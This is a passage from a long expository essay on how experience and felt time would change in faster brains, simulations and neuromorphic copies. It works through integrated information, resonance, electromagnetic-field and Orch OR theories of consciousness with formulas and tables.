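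The theory's answer should depend on the wiring, though this too is an inference. If each device is separate and connects to the others as the old neuron did, it could count as a single unit, provided its insides are irreducible enough, and her experience might survive. But if the surgeons later moved all the devices' programs onto one shared computer, her experience would end, and she would not report any difference. That is hard to believe, but it is a decisive objection only for someone who already thinks such sincere reports must be true.

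As it stands, φ is also not well defined for real physical systems, so it may have no definite value in a brain. The mathematics requires separate two-state units that change in steps, while fundamental physics describes fields that vary continuously. Nobody has computed φ for a real physical system. Leung and Tsuchiya's figures for flies are proxies, calculated from two recording channels at a time.

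The result for the accelerated brain is less vulnerable to this than most of the theory, because it requires only that two systems with the same causal table have the same φ, whatever that value is. The match is exact if everything speeds up, including the smallest physical changes. But in any device that people could build, the neurons would run faster and the underlying physics would not, so the grain of a neuromorphic copy isn't simply 30 milliseconds divided by k. Researchers would have to find it from the hardware, and a circuit that works differently inside from a neuron might have its highest φ at a quite different interval.

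## Would experience speed up if it were carried by brain rhythms or electromagnetic fields?

Integrated information theory locates experience in a causal structure that nobody can yet measure in a real brain. Other theorists tie experience to something electrodes can detect, either rhythms that large groups of neurons share or the electromagnetic field that the neurons' currents produce. Both have a measurable pace, so it is fairly easy to work out how they would change in a faster brain. It is harder to say how the experience would change, because these theorists say little about brains that run at another speed.

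### From 40 hertz to resonance

In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that people become aware of what they see when the relevant neurons fire in step, about 40 times per second. They wanted to explain binding, which is how a person sees one ball even though different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement. Firing in step could mark the neurons that are responding to the same thing. UC Santa Barbara's *Frontiers Editorial* (2024) credits their paper with the idea of "neural correlates of consciousness", the brain activity that goes with an experience.

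Wolf Singer and his colleagues later found that neurons in a monkey's brain fired in synchrony when the animal attended to a stimulus. But synchrony can't be enough for consciousness, because large areas of the brain also synchronize during epileptic seizures in which the person is unconscious. By 2003 Crick and Koch no longer thought that 40-hertz synchrony was sufficient, and suggested that it might help one group of neurons win a competition with others. If that is its role, the rhythm matters because of its effects on neurons, and a simulated rhythm would have the corresponding effects on simulated neurons at any speed.

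Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, give rhythm a much larger role. They start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least a trace of experience, and ask how tiny experiences could combine into a human one. They propose that this happens through resonance. When nearby things oscillate at the same frequency, as fireflies do when they flash together, they exchange more information more quickly, and their separate experiences join into a bigger one. The small experiences continue inside it, whereas under the exclusion rule of integrated information theory they would not exist.

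The theory includes a rule for how large a conscious unit can be:

x = v/f

Here v is the speed at which the signals travel, f is the frequency of the shared rhythm, and x is the distance a signal covers in one cycle. Parts further apart than x can't affect each other within a cycle. For gamma waves (roughly 30 to 80 hertz) across the whole human brain, Hunt and Schooler take v as 10 metres per second and f as 40 hertz, so x is 25 centimetres. Hunt adds in *Calculating the Boundaries of Consciousness in General Resonance Theory* (2020) that if the parts share several rhythms, the slowest one sets the limit.

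The effect of a speedup depends on whether the signals speed up along with the rhythm:

| What speeds up | Signal speed | Frequency | Largest conscious unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 m/s | 40 Hz | 25 cm |
| Rhythm, 2 times | 10 m/s | 80 Hz | 12.5 cm |
| Rhythm and signals, 2 times | 20 m/s | 80 Hz | 25 cm |
| Rhythm, 1,000 times | 10 m/s | 40,000 Hz | 0.25 mm |
| Rhythm and signals, 1,000 times | 10,000 m/s | 40,000 Hz | 25 cm |

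A human brain is about 17 centimetres long. If the gamma rhythm doubled in frequency but signals travelled no faster, a unit based on it could no longer span the brain. At 1,000 times the frequency, the person would break up into many units a quarter of a millimetre across. A slower shared rhythm could speed up more before the unit became too small. Hunt and Schooler's figures for theta waves, 3 metres per second and about 5 hertz, give a unit of 60 centimetres, so theta could run 3.5 times faster and its unit would still span the brain. If signals and rhythm speed up equally, the two changes cancel out and the unit keeps its size. Hunt and Schooler do not discuss faster brains, so these results are inferences from their formula.

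The formula's result depends on the speed chosen for v. Hunt and Schooler's figures for beta waves, 0.23 metres per second and about 25 hertz, give a unit less than a centimetre across. Closer To Truth's *Hunt and Schooler's General Resonance Theory*, a summary that Hunt checked in 2025, gives a speed of up to 47 kilometres per second for electromagnetic waves in grey matter. That seems the more relevant speed, since the theory takes electromagnetic fields to be the main seat of consciousness. But dividing it by 40 hertz gives a limit of more than a kilometre. Two neighbours still wouldn't share a mind, because their brains don't share a rhythm, but the limit wouldn't explain why their minds are separate. Gómez-Emilsson makes a similar criticism in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*. He agrees that resonance binds experiences together but thinks that the topology of the field, roughly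 how it divides into closed regions, sets their boundaries.

The formula also does not specify how long an experience feels. Hunt and Schooler come closest to this question when they discuss the neuroscientist Semir Zeki, who thinks the brain contains consciousness at several levels. They take his view to imply that the levels experience the same event for different durations, and that the unified consciousness at the top has the longest moments. A natural addition is that a moment lasts for one cycle of the slowest shared rhythm. Each moment would then be k times shorter by the clock in a brain sped up k times.

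### Why mammals have similar rhythms

If experience required particular frequencies, evolution might have kept them fixed, and to a large extent it has. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, reviewed recordings from mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of 17,000. They found every known human brain rhythm in the other mammals studied, mostly at nearly the same frequency. *The brain timewise* contrasts this with breathing and heart rate, which are slower in larger animals. Breathing ranges from about one breath every two minutes in large aquatic mammals to 100 per minute in mice.

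Maintaining a constant frequency is harder in a large brain because signals have farther to travel. The two halves of a mouse's brain are 5 to 10 millimetres apart, and a signal travelling at 5 metres per second crosses that distance in 1 or 2 milliseconds. In a human brain the distance is 70 to 140 millimetres, so the crossing would take 14 to 28 milliseconds at the same speed, which can be longer than a whole 40-hertz cycle. Large brains compensate with a small number of very thick, well-insulated nerve fibres, since speed increases roughly in proportion to thickness. Most of the fibres that connect the two halves of the human brain are less than 0.8 micrometres across, but the thickest 0.1% can exceed 10 micrometres.

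In terms of Hunt and Schooler's formula, the frequency f has stayed the same while the speed v has increased with brain size. For example, Buzsáki and colleagues report that slow waves during sleep travel at 1.2 to 7 metres per second in people but only 0.02 to 0.1 in rats. At one wave per second, a signal would cover at least about the length of the brain between waves in both species.

But the constancy has exceptions, such as the theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. It runs at 6 to 10 hertz in rodents, 4 to 6 in carnivores and 1 to 4 in humans. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* describes a rhythm of about 2 hertz that organises memory processing in people, and proposes that it does the same coordinating job as faster rhythms in smaller brains. If so, the rhythm's relation to the brain's other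 activity matters more than its frequency.

Buzsáki and colleagues explain the constancy of the other rhythms by the timing of neurons, synapses and muscles. Neurons add up their inputs over a limited time, synapses change strength only if the neurons on either side fire within a narrow interval of each other, and muscles contract at similar speeds in all mammals. In an accelerated brain the neurons and synapses would speed up too, and so would the muscles if the body were also accelerated. The constancy is therefore good evidence that rhythms have to fit the timing of the cells and muscles around them, but weak evidence that experience needs 40 cycles per second.

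If experience kept pace with gamma waves, a mouse's second would contain about as much experience as a person's, however fast the mouse's metabolism, which would count against the idea that small animals live in slow motion. But gamma cycles are a doubtful unit of felt time. In a single person, their frequency can range from 30 to 80 hertz depending on the stimulus. If felt time depended on the number of cycles, a picture that evoked a 60-hertz rhythm should seem to last twice as long as one that evoked a 30-hertz rhythm, and nothing in ordinary vision suggests this.

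The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in his 2020 book *Metazoa* that a brain is more than a network of cells that switch one another on and off. Its cells also affect each other diffusely, and together they produce large-scale dynamic patterns, including rhythms. He suggests that these patterns are part of what experience is, rather than causes of it. A computer that calculates what each neuron will do next doesn't have these patterns, so his view gives reason to doubt that either the fast or the slow simulation has experience.

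What his view implies for a faster brain depends largely on how exact a physical match he requires. Campero and colleagues call his position fine-grained functionalism because it treats small details of how a system works as essential. An accelerated brain has the same patterns as an ordinary brain, in the same order and proportions, and differs only in how many milliseconds they take. The claim that experience partly consists of such patterns doesn't settle whether that difference matters.

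### What a field would add

When a neuron is active, currents flow through the fluid around it and create a weak electric field. The fields of many neurons reinforce one another if the neurons fire in step and largely cancel if they fire at different times. In 2002 Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett independently proposed that this combined field is what has the experience. That would explain why awareness goes with synchrony, because only neurons that fire together contribute strongly to the field.

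The neurons' charges and currents determine the field, so in principle one could work out everything in it from the neurons. According to McFadden, the field adds unity. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, he contrasts the field with a computer that predicts the weather. The computer's last logic gate outputs "rain", which in one sense combines everything that went into the forecast, but the gates operated at different times, so no physical thing ever contained all the information at once. A field does, because its value at each point reflects all the charges around it. Bennett similarly proposed that all the ingredients of a moment must be present together, like the notes of a chord, but he didn't apply this idea to fields.

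McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, calls his view the conscious electromagnetic information theory. He thinks the field also affects the brain by slightly changing the voltage across cell membranes, which can trigger neurons that are already close to firing. He identifies this influence with conscious will. In his theory, unconscious processing, such as the muscle control needed to ride a bicycle, happens in the neurons alone and can run in parallel. Conscious thought has only one field, which is why people can't do long division while chatting with a friend.

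Pockett, by contrast, considers consciousness an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own, according to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality*. In her proposal, as Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, a conscious field has negative, positive, neutral and positive regions, in that order, through the cortex, and enough power at frequencies between 1 and 100 hertz.

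A computer simulating a brain also has an electromagnetic field, but that field comes from the computer's circuits, not from the simulated neurons. If a chip simulates a brain 1,000 times faster than normal, one cycle of a simulated 40-hertz rhythm takes 25 microseconds, during which a 3-gigahertz processor ticks 75,000 times. At each tick, charges move wherever the chip stores and processes the numbers it is using. If the program moved a simulated neuron to another part of the memory, the chip's field would change but the simulated brain would not. Changing the clock speed makes the chip's field fluctuate faster or slower, but does not make it resemble a brain's. Engineers also try to stop the field from influencing the circuits, because interference causes errors.

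Even a more detailed brain simulation would not produce the brain's electromagnetic field. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, simulate the inside of neurons, their membranes and the fluid outside as a single system, where most models calculate the neuron and its surroundings separately. A whole-brain simulation of this kind could include every effect of the field on the neurons. Percy and colleagues make the general point that a computer can simulate how a field processes information, at least approximately, but can't supply the field's physical properties. Someone who thinks the field matters only because of its effects on neurons should therefore accept the simulation as conscious. McFadden instead claims that experience needs a physical field, mainly on the basis of the argument about unity.

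That argument can also undermine any conclusion about time. In Percy and colleagues' summary, McFadden attributes the unity of experience to the field having no extension in space or time in its own frame of reference. Relativity does imply that no time passes along the path of a light ray, but it gives light no frame of reference of its own. The brain's slowly changing fields also stay close to the charges that produce them instead of travelling away as light does. If the idea were right, the field's activity would have no duration in that frame, and the theory could not explain why an hour feels longer than a minute, even in an ordinary brain.

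### Gold foil, wires and weak fields

The earliest experiments on this subject tested an older theory by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, that when people see a shape, electric currents in the cortex form a corresponding pattern. In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes placed strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and inserted gold pins into that of another. Metal conducts far better than brain tissue, so it should have distorted the currents. The monkeys could still tell apart the patterns they had learned. Roger Sperry and his colleagues got similar results with cats in 1955, after inserting tantalum wires or insulating mica plates into the visual cortex or cutting criss-cross slices through it.

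These experiments are strong evidence against Köhler's theory, which required currents to flow freely across the cortex. They are weaker evidence against McFadden's, because a strip of foil evens out the voltage along its own surface but can leave differences through the depth of the cortex, and it covers only a small part of the brain's field. They can't refute Pockett's, because if experience is a by-product without effects, animals would pass the test even if the metal had changed what they saw.

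Pockett's own proposed test has the same weakness. Percy and colleagues explain that it would use electrodes to cancel the local field while the neurons went on firing as before. But the person would then report seeing everything normally, whether or not the experience had gone, because speech depends on that firing.

The best direct evidence that fields affect neurons comes from slices of rat cortex. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin, Markram and Koch (2011) used up to 12 fine glass electrodes around a single neuron. They blocked the synapses with drugs so that any effect had to come from the field, then passed a weak oscillating current through the fluid 50 to 150 micrometres away. The field changed the voltage across the neuron's membrane by less than half a millivolt, far too little to make a resting neuron fire.

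They then injected current into 25 neurons to make them fire steadily. The field didn't change how often the neurons fired, but it shifted the timing, so that impulses tended to come at a particular phase of the oscillation. A field of 0.74 millivolts per millimetre was enough at 1 hertz, but at 30 hertz it had to reach 5.58, slightly above the 5 millivolts per millimetre that living brains rarely exceed. Weak fields therefore influence the timing of impulses mainly when they change slowly, while theories of consciousness usually emphasise fast gamma waves. A real brain might be more sensitive than these slices, since its field affects thousands of neurons at once and their synapses are working.

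McFadden also cites work by Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller, who found that the neurons that hold an item in working memory change from trial to trial while the electric field stays much the same. He takes this as evidence that the memory is in the field. But the field sums the activity of many neurons, and such a sum is usually steadier than the individual neurons, even if it has no effect on anything.

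More recent findings confirm that neurons can influence each other through fields, but mostly at close range. McFadden describes a 2025 fruit fly study in which a membrane channel tuned how sensitive taste neurons were to their neighbours' fields, and the human version of the channel could replace the fly's. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* models a connection in the cerebellum where a cap of tissue around the end of one cell confines that cell's currents and makes the next cell more sensitive to them. Neither case shows that a single field coordinates the whole brain.

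Freeman, a neuroscientist whom Hunt and Schooler quote, argued that gamma waves synchronise across the cortex too quickly for synapses alone to explain. Buzsáki and colleagues explain this without electromagnetic fields. Thick fibres shorten the delays between groups of neurons, and in simulations three or more groups with similar natural rhythms can synchronise despite the delays.

Percy and colleagues reviewed 21 field theories in 2025. Sixteen included at least one specific, testable mechanism, but none had passed a direct test. For McFadden's theory, they propose checking whether the field in the motor cortex is strong enough to influence neurons in the 200 milliseconds before a person chooses to move a finger. They also predict fewer substantial field effects when people's minds wander than when they play a demanding video game. A positive result would support a role for fields in control,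 but it wouldn't show that the field itself has the experience.

### What each theory implies for the four cases

Apart from McFadden's prediction that conventional computers will never be conscious, the entries in the table are inferences.

| Case | If a rhythm matters only for coordinating neurons | Hunt and Schooler's theory | McFadden's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated brain | Same experiences, k times faster | Same size of conscious unit, with cycles k times shorter | Same field patterns, k times faster |
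| Fast simulation | Same experiences, k times faster | No human-like experience | No experience |
| Slow simulation | Same experiences, more slowly | No human-like experience | No experience |
| Neuromorphic copy | Same experiences, k times faster | Possible, if its parts share the right resonances | Possible, if its parts produce a suitable field and respond to it |

Hunt and Schooler conclude that simulations would have no human-like experience, but they don't rule out experience altogether, because their theory applies to all matter. Jones and Hunt (2023), in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, stress that the theory isn't limited to brains or even to living things. On this view, a chip would have some rudimentary experience that depended on its own oscillations, whatever program it was running.

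A neuromorphic copy would also need the right field strength, which doesn't scale by itself. The voltage at a distance r from a small source of current I, in a material of resistivity ρ, is

V = ρI/(4πr)

A neuron that runs k times faster moves the same charge in 1/k of the time, so its current is k times larger. In the accelerated brain, the charged atoms in the surrounding fluid also drift k times faster. This makes the fluid's resistivity ρ k times smaller, so the voltage stays the same. The resistivity of ordinary materials would not fall in this way, so if a device moved as much charge as the neurons do, but 1,000 times faster, a field of 1 millivolt per millimetre would become 1 volt per millimetre. The device's parts would influence one another far more strongly than neurons do, and it would behave differently from the brain. Engineers could correct this by moving 1,000 times less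 charge.

Artificial evolution has already produced something like the machine McFadden wants, on a tiny scale. A group at the University of Sussex started with randomly configured chips and repeatedly selected those that were slightly better at telling two musical tones apart. After 5,000 generations, one chip did this well. Some of its components had no wires to the inputs or outputs, yet the chip worked worse without them, and the group concluded that they were probably acting through electromagnetic coupling. McFadden proposes to build on this with a hybrid computer whose logic circuits would both create a shared field and respond to it. If it worked, its conscious processing would go as fast as the field patterns changed, and he gives no reason to expect a human pace.

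None of these theories is clear about whether a rhythm must keep its absolute frequency or only its relation to the other rhythms. Hunt and Schooler come closest to the relative view, suggesting that each mind has its own "resonance signature", an average frequency that drifts over time and differs slightly between Schooler and his mother or his cat. Pockett's range of 1 to 100 hertz, taken literally, implies that absolute frequency matters. At k = 1,000, activity in that range would move to between 1,000 and 100,000 hertz, and an accelerated brain would no longer qualify even if all its field patterns were intact. A strict gamma requirement would be even tighter, because a 40-hertz rhythm leaves the 30-to-80-hertz band as soon as k passes 2.

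Percy and colleagues think that theorists should not apply numbers from human brains directly to other systems. One theory they examine, Alexander and Andrew Fingelkurts' operational architectonics, says that a simple experience arises from a stable pattern of brain activity lasting roughly 100 to 900 milliseconds. For an artificial system, Percy and colleagues suggest looking instead for patterns that last longer than a signal takes to cross the device. An accelerated brain would meet that criterion at any k, since the patterns and the crossing time shrink together. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* cites a finding that conscious perception goes with bursts of gamma synchrony lasting about 230 milliseconds, or between 7 and 18 cycles at gamma frequencies. In an ordinary brain nobody can tell whether the milliseconds or the cycles matter, but at k = 1,000 the burst would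 have the same number of cycles and last only about 0.23 milliseconds.

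## What would make conscious moments come faster in the Penrose–Hameroff theory?

In orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), the theory of the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, each conscious moment is a quantum event inside neurons. The theory ties the pace of experience to gravity, and the event comes sooner when more matter takes part. Faster neurons speed up brain rhythms and electromagnetic fields, but they don't make gravity stronger.

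### A collapse that needs no observer

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places or two states at once, which physicists call a superposition. Any measurement finds it in only one of them. Physicists call this change the collapse, or reduction, of the quantum state, and they disagree about what causes it. Penrose's answer starts from general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. An object in two places at once would curve them in two ways at once, and he thinks that such a split is unstable and ends by itself, without an observer. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, estimate how long it lasts:

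τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is the average time until collapse and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass, roughly the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their gravity. Larger masses therefore collapse sooner. A lone electron might take thousands of years or more to collapse, and a 10-kilogram cat less than 10^-43 seconds.

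Hameroff proposed that this might happen in microtubules, protein tubes 25 nanometres wide that act as a scaffold inside cells. They are made of a protein called tubulin, and each neuron has about a billion tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that many tubulins enter a shared superposition and interact like the parts of a quantum computer until the superposition collapses. The collapse leaves each tubulin in one definite state, and these states influence whether the neuron fires.

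A collapse counts as a fully conscious moment only if the superposition carries organised information and stays isolated from its surroundings until it collapses on its own. Otherwise the outcome is random, and the event has at most a trace of "proto-conscious" experience. In an article for general readers, Hameroff and Penrose write that sequences of these moments "create a flow of time".

### Forty moments per second

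Hameroff and Penrose take the rate of conscious moments from the gamma rhythm. At 40 per second, each moment takes 25 milliseconds, so E_G must be ħ divided by 0.025 seconds, or 4.2 × 10^-33 joules. The random heat energy of a single molecule at body temperature is about a trillion times larger. Jack Tuszynski and his colleagues objected that so little energy could hardly affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts and doesn't push anything.

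To convert the energy into an amount of tubulin, Hameroff and Penrose assume that the superposition shifts each carbon nucleus by about its own diameter. The energy for one nucleus of mass m is then about Gm²/a, or 1.1 × 10^-47 joules, where G is the gravitational constant and a is the radius of the nucleus, which they take to be 2.5 × 10^-15 metres. A 25-millisecond moment therefore needs about 4 × 10^14 nuclei. They estimate that this is 20 billion tubulins, or 20,000 neurons if 0.1% of each neuron's tubulin takes part. They call their figures extremely rough.

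In the table, the first two tubulin figures are theirs. The others assume that the energy grows in proportion to the number of tubulins.

| Average time to collapse | Moments per second | Energy (joules) | Tubulins | Neurons, if 0.1% of their tubulin takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 2 | 2.1 × 10^-34 | 10^9 | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 40 | 4.2 × 10^-33 | 2 × 10^10 | 20,000 |
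| 12.5 milliseconds | 80 | 8.4 × 10^-33 | 4 × 10^10 | 40,000 |
| 25 microseconds | 40,000 | 4.2 × 10^-30 | 2 × 10^13 | 20 million |
| 10 nanoseconds | 100 million | 1.1 × 10^-26 | 5 × 10^16 | 50 billion |

Halving the time doubles the energy, so 80 moments per second would take twice as much tubulin as 40. Hameroff and Penrose add that the factor might be only √2, about 1.4, because the energy grows with the square of the mass if all of it moves as one body. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the energy of a 25-millisecond event as about 10^-29 joules. Their own formula would turn that into roughly 95,000 moments per second.)

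Penrose and Hameroff also suggest that E_G determines how intense a moment is. If so, moments can't come twice as fast without each one becoming twice as intense. On the step-count view, by contrast, a faster run produces the same experience sooner. Penrose and Hameroff do allow that a brain could become more intensely conscious without shortening its moments, by running several collapses in parallel.

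The formula also makes slow experience likely in very small nervous systems. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that worms with about 300 neurons could have reached a collapse in under a minute, and they expect such moments to be dull and out of step with events. This doesn't contradict people who infer from flicker vision that small animals have faster experience and see the world in slow motion, because even a bee has far more tubulin than it would need for 40 moments per second.

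### Irregular collapses and beat frequencies

The formula gives only an average time to collapse, which Hameroff and Penrose compare to a half-life in radioactive decay. If collapses came at random with an average wait of 25 milliseconds, a third of the waits would be shorter than 10 milliseconds and about one in seven would be longer than 50. Such irregular waits match a steady 40-hertz rhythm poorly, as Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge.

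In 2014 Penrose and Hameroff therefore proposed another source for the rhythm. When two piano strings are slightly out of tune, the sound swells and fades at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. Microtubules might similarly vibrate at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 hertz, producing a beat of 40 hertz. In this version, the collapse turns the superposition into an ordinary oscillation at the beat frequency, instead of putting the tubulin in one state or the other. A superposition would no longer have to survive for 25 milliseconds, and they suggest 10 nanoseconds might be enough.

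A 10-nanosecond collapse requires much more mass. Hameroff and Penrose estimate 10^18 tubulins, which is every tubulin in a billion neurons and 20 times the figure in the table. The timing is also inconsistent with their assumption that collapse takes much longer than one vibration. At 10 million hertz, a vibration takes 100 nanoseconds, ten times as long as the collapse.

In the original version of the theory, the brain has to put more tubulin into each superposition to speed up experience. In the version with beats, it only has to widen the gap between the frequencies of the two vibrations, for example from 40 hertz to 80. It is unclear what would count as one moment, since the collapses could come millions of times per second while the beat came 40 times. Hameroff and Penrose also consider moments several hundred milliseconds apart, so their proposals range from a few moments per second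 to many millions. This makes it hard to say how much experience an hour contains.

### Do more moments slow the world down?

Hameroff has been more definite about felt time. In the 2012 EnlightenNext interview *Finding Spirit in the Fabric of Space & Time*, he suggests that gamma may rise from about 40 to 80 hertz in a car crash, so that the outside world seems to move half as fast. Michael Jordan said that when he was playing well, the other team seemed to be in slow motion, and Hameroff thinks Jordan may have had 60 to 80 conscious moments per second while his opponents had 40. Hameroff is more cautious in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, where he writes that faster moments "may correlate" with a slower flow of time.

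The argument depends on felt duration being a count of moments, as in Merino-Rajme's account, and the collapse formula doesn't imply this. Hameroff offers no recordings of gamma during an emergency. In the free-fall experiment, the 36% increase in estimated duration would correspond to 54 moments per second instead of 40, but the volunteers' vision did not get faster. Gamma frequency also varies naturally in ordinary vision, which is also evidence against the idea.

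Hameroff's best example of faster conscious moments is meditation. He says that Buddhist monks in a Wisconsin laboratory had gamma at 80 to 100 hertz, while control subjects had gamma at 40. But according to the 2026 review *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, that study, by Antoine Lutz and his colleagues, found high-amplitude gamma at 25 to 42 hertz. The ratio of gamma to slower rhythms increased with hours of practice. The monks' gamma was stronger, which doesn't mean it was faster.

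*Increased Gamma Brainwave Amplitude Compared to Control in Three Different Meditation Traditions* reports that experienced meditators had more power than controls between 60 and 110 hertz. But more power in that range doesn't show that a 40-hertz rhythm has sped up. Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous enhancement of stimulus-induced and stimulus-free gamma in open-eye meditators*, measured gamma activity in 30 meditators, who had practised for an average of more than 10,000 hours, and 30 matched controls.

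The gamma that goes with meditation is a rise in power across all frequencies above about 25 hertz, with no peak, so it has no single rhythm whose cycles could be counted as moments. Biswas and colleagues also showed the participants striped patterns, which do produce a gamma rhythm with a definite peak, and this rhythm was stronger in the meditators too. Neither kind of gamma correlated with how mindful or stressed people said they were, or with their reports of mystical experience. These results remove Orch OR's main example of people who have conscious moments at twice the usual rate, but they don't refute the theory.

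### Can a superposition survive in a warm brain?

Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence would take about 10^-13 seconds in a microtubule at body temperature, which is 250 billion times too short for a 25-millisecond moment. Hameroff and Penrose object that Tegmark assumed a superposition whose two parts were 24 nanometres apart, about 10 million times the distance they assume. Correcting this alone would lengthen the time to about a microsecond. Scott Hagan and his colleagues made further changes and arrived at 10^-4 to 10^-3 seconds.

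Even the longest of these times is too short for the original theory by a factor of 25, though it would be long enough for the beat version. Hameroff and Penrose also cite Anirban Bandyopadhyay's finding that single microtubules resonate at 10,000 hertz, which they treat as evidence that superpositions last 10^-4 seconds. But the period of a vibration is not the lifetime of a superposition, since an object such as a tuning fork can resonate without being in a superposition.

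Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, argue that Tegmark's estimate also fails because it treats the brain as a system in thermal equilibrium, which no living thing is. They cite an experiment in which microtubule structures showed superradiance, a collective quantum emission of light, at room temperature, with a stronger effect in larger structures. This is good evidence that warm microtubules can have some quantum effects. But superradiance involves electrons sharing energy from light, usually for nanoseconds or less, while Orch OR needs enough displaced mass for gravity to matter.

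Wiest and Puniani also cite brain scans by Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez, who found an unusual MRI signal that was related to short-term memory and differed between sleep and waking. Kerskens and López Pérez interpreted it as a sign of quantum entanglement, a link that makes separate particles behave as one system. Another researcher has challenged this interpretation, and the scans don't show whether microtubules are involved. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, a 2025 paper that tries to strengthen Orch OR, acknowledges that nobody has proved microtubules are entangled across neurons. A 2026 review, *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, finds no demonstration of quantum processing by microtubules in a living organism.

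### Anaesthetics and falling masses

Anaesthetics provide the most direct link between microtubules and consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose describe an experiment in which a fluorescent anaesthetic stopped tadpoles from moving when it bound to microtubules in their brains. In work from Wiest's laboratory, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane.

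These experiments suggest that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but they don't show that a quantum process is responsible. Microtubules also carry supplies to synapses, so disturbing them could affect consciousness in ordinary ways. Earlier, Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that gout patients who take colchicine, which disrupts microtubules, stay conscious. Hameroff and Penrose replied that the drug doesn't reach the brain, and that animals seem to lose consciousness when researchers infuse it there. But a drug that damages the scaffolding of brain cells might cause unconsciousness under any theory. A more specific test would compare isotopes of an anaesthetic that are chemically alike but differ in nuclear spin, a quantum property.

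Physicists can also test the collapse rule without a brain. Lajos Diósi proposed a similar rule before Penrose, and in his version collapsing matter gives off faint radiation. Donadi and colleagues (2021) looked for that radiation in an underground laboratory, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* reports that they refuted Diósi's prediction, but that Penrose's version survives because it involves no radiation. Derakhshani and colleagues (2022) applied the result to Orch OR and concluded that the theory is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest radiating version of the collapse rule.

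Penrose can avoid that conclusion only by relying on a collapse process whose physics nobody has worked out. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) criticized Orch OR for appealing to a new theory of nature, since physicists have no accepted theory of quantum gravity. Hameroff and Penrose propose testing the collapse process directly by putting a crystal cube 10 micrometres wide into a superposition of two places a nuclear diameter apart and seeing whether it collapses within seconds or minutes.

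### A quantum account of perceptual cycles

Wiest and Puniani use Orch OR to explain why perception should come in separate cycles, though other researchers still dispute that it does. They argue that perception updates in jumps, while standard models of neurons change continuously. In binocular rivalry, for example, what a person sees switches abruptly, and bursts of gamma synchrony recur several times per second. They think the collapse of a quantum state explains the cycles naturally because it is itself a jump.

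Hameroff and Penrose admit that a threshold could also produce jumps in an ordinary neural model, as when a neuron fires. They object that nothing in such a model would explain why crossing one threshold starts a conscious moment when countless others are crossed unconsciously. But they don't explain why a collapse is conscious either. They assume this as a basic part of the theory.

If gravity alone set the length of a cycle, the cycles would be irregular, because collapse would happen at random times. If a brain rhythm keeps them regular by starting and ending each superposition, the rhythm sets the pace, and the collapse formula only determines how much tubulin has to take part. A test of timing would also be hard to interpret, because Hameroff and Penrose suggest that quantum effects let an experience refer back in time by 500 milliseconds or more. A mismatch between the time of a collapse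 and a person's report therefore wouldn't count against the theory.

### What would speed up an artificial mind?

An ordinary computer has no large, isolated superposition to collapse. Its bits are in definite states and constantly interact with their surroundings, and a faster clock only makes them switch more often. Orch OR therefore implies that neither the fast nor the slow simulation has human-like experience.

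Penrose also doubts that any program could reproduce what a brain does. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. Penrose argues that human understanding goes beyond such rules, and that quantum collapse makes choices that no program can calculate. *Consciousness, the brain, and space-time geometry* states that this non-computability "distinguishes our minds from classical computers". If he is right, even a perfect model of the neurons would sometimes choose differently from the person, however fast it ran. Grush and Churchland, among others, reject the argument from Gödel.

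Quantum computers usually put electrons or other very light things in superposition. In *The conscious connection*, Hameroff and Powell calculate that 10 million superposed electrons would take about a year to collapse. At that rate, a device would need about 10^16 of them for 40 moments per second, and running its operations faster wouldn't help. They suggest coupling the electrons to heavier structures, perhaps cage-shaped carbon molecules. They estimate that a one-kilogram rock in superposition would collapse in 10^-12 seconds, but they doubt that it would be conscious. A neuromorphic copy would need its own superpositions, and their mass would determine how fast its moments came, however quickly its circuits switched.

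The accelerated brain is the hardest case because, by definition, every physical process in it runs k times faster. If that includes collapse, E_G must be k times larger for the same masses, so gravity must be k times stronger. The person would then have k times as many conscious moments per clock second.

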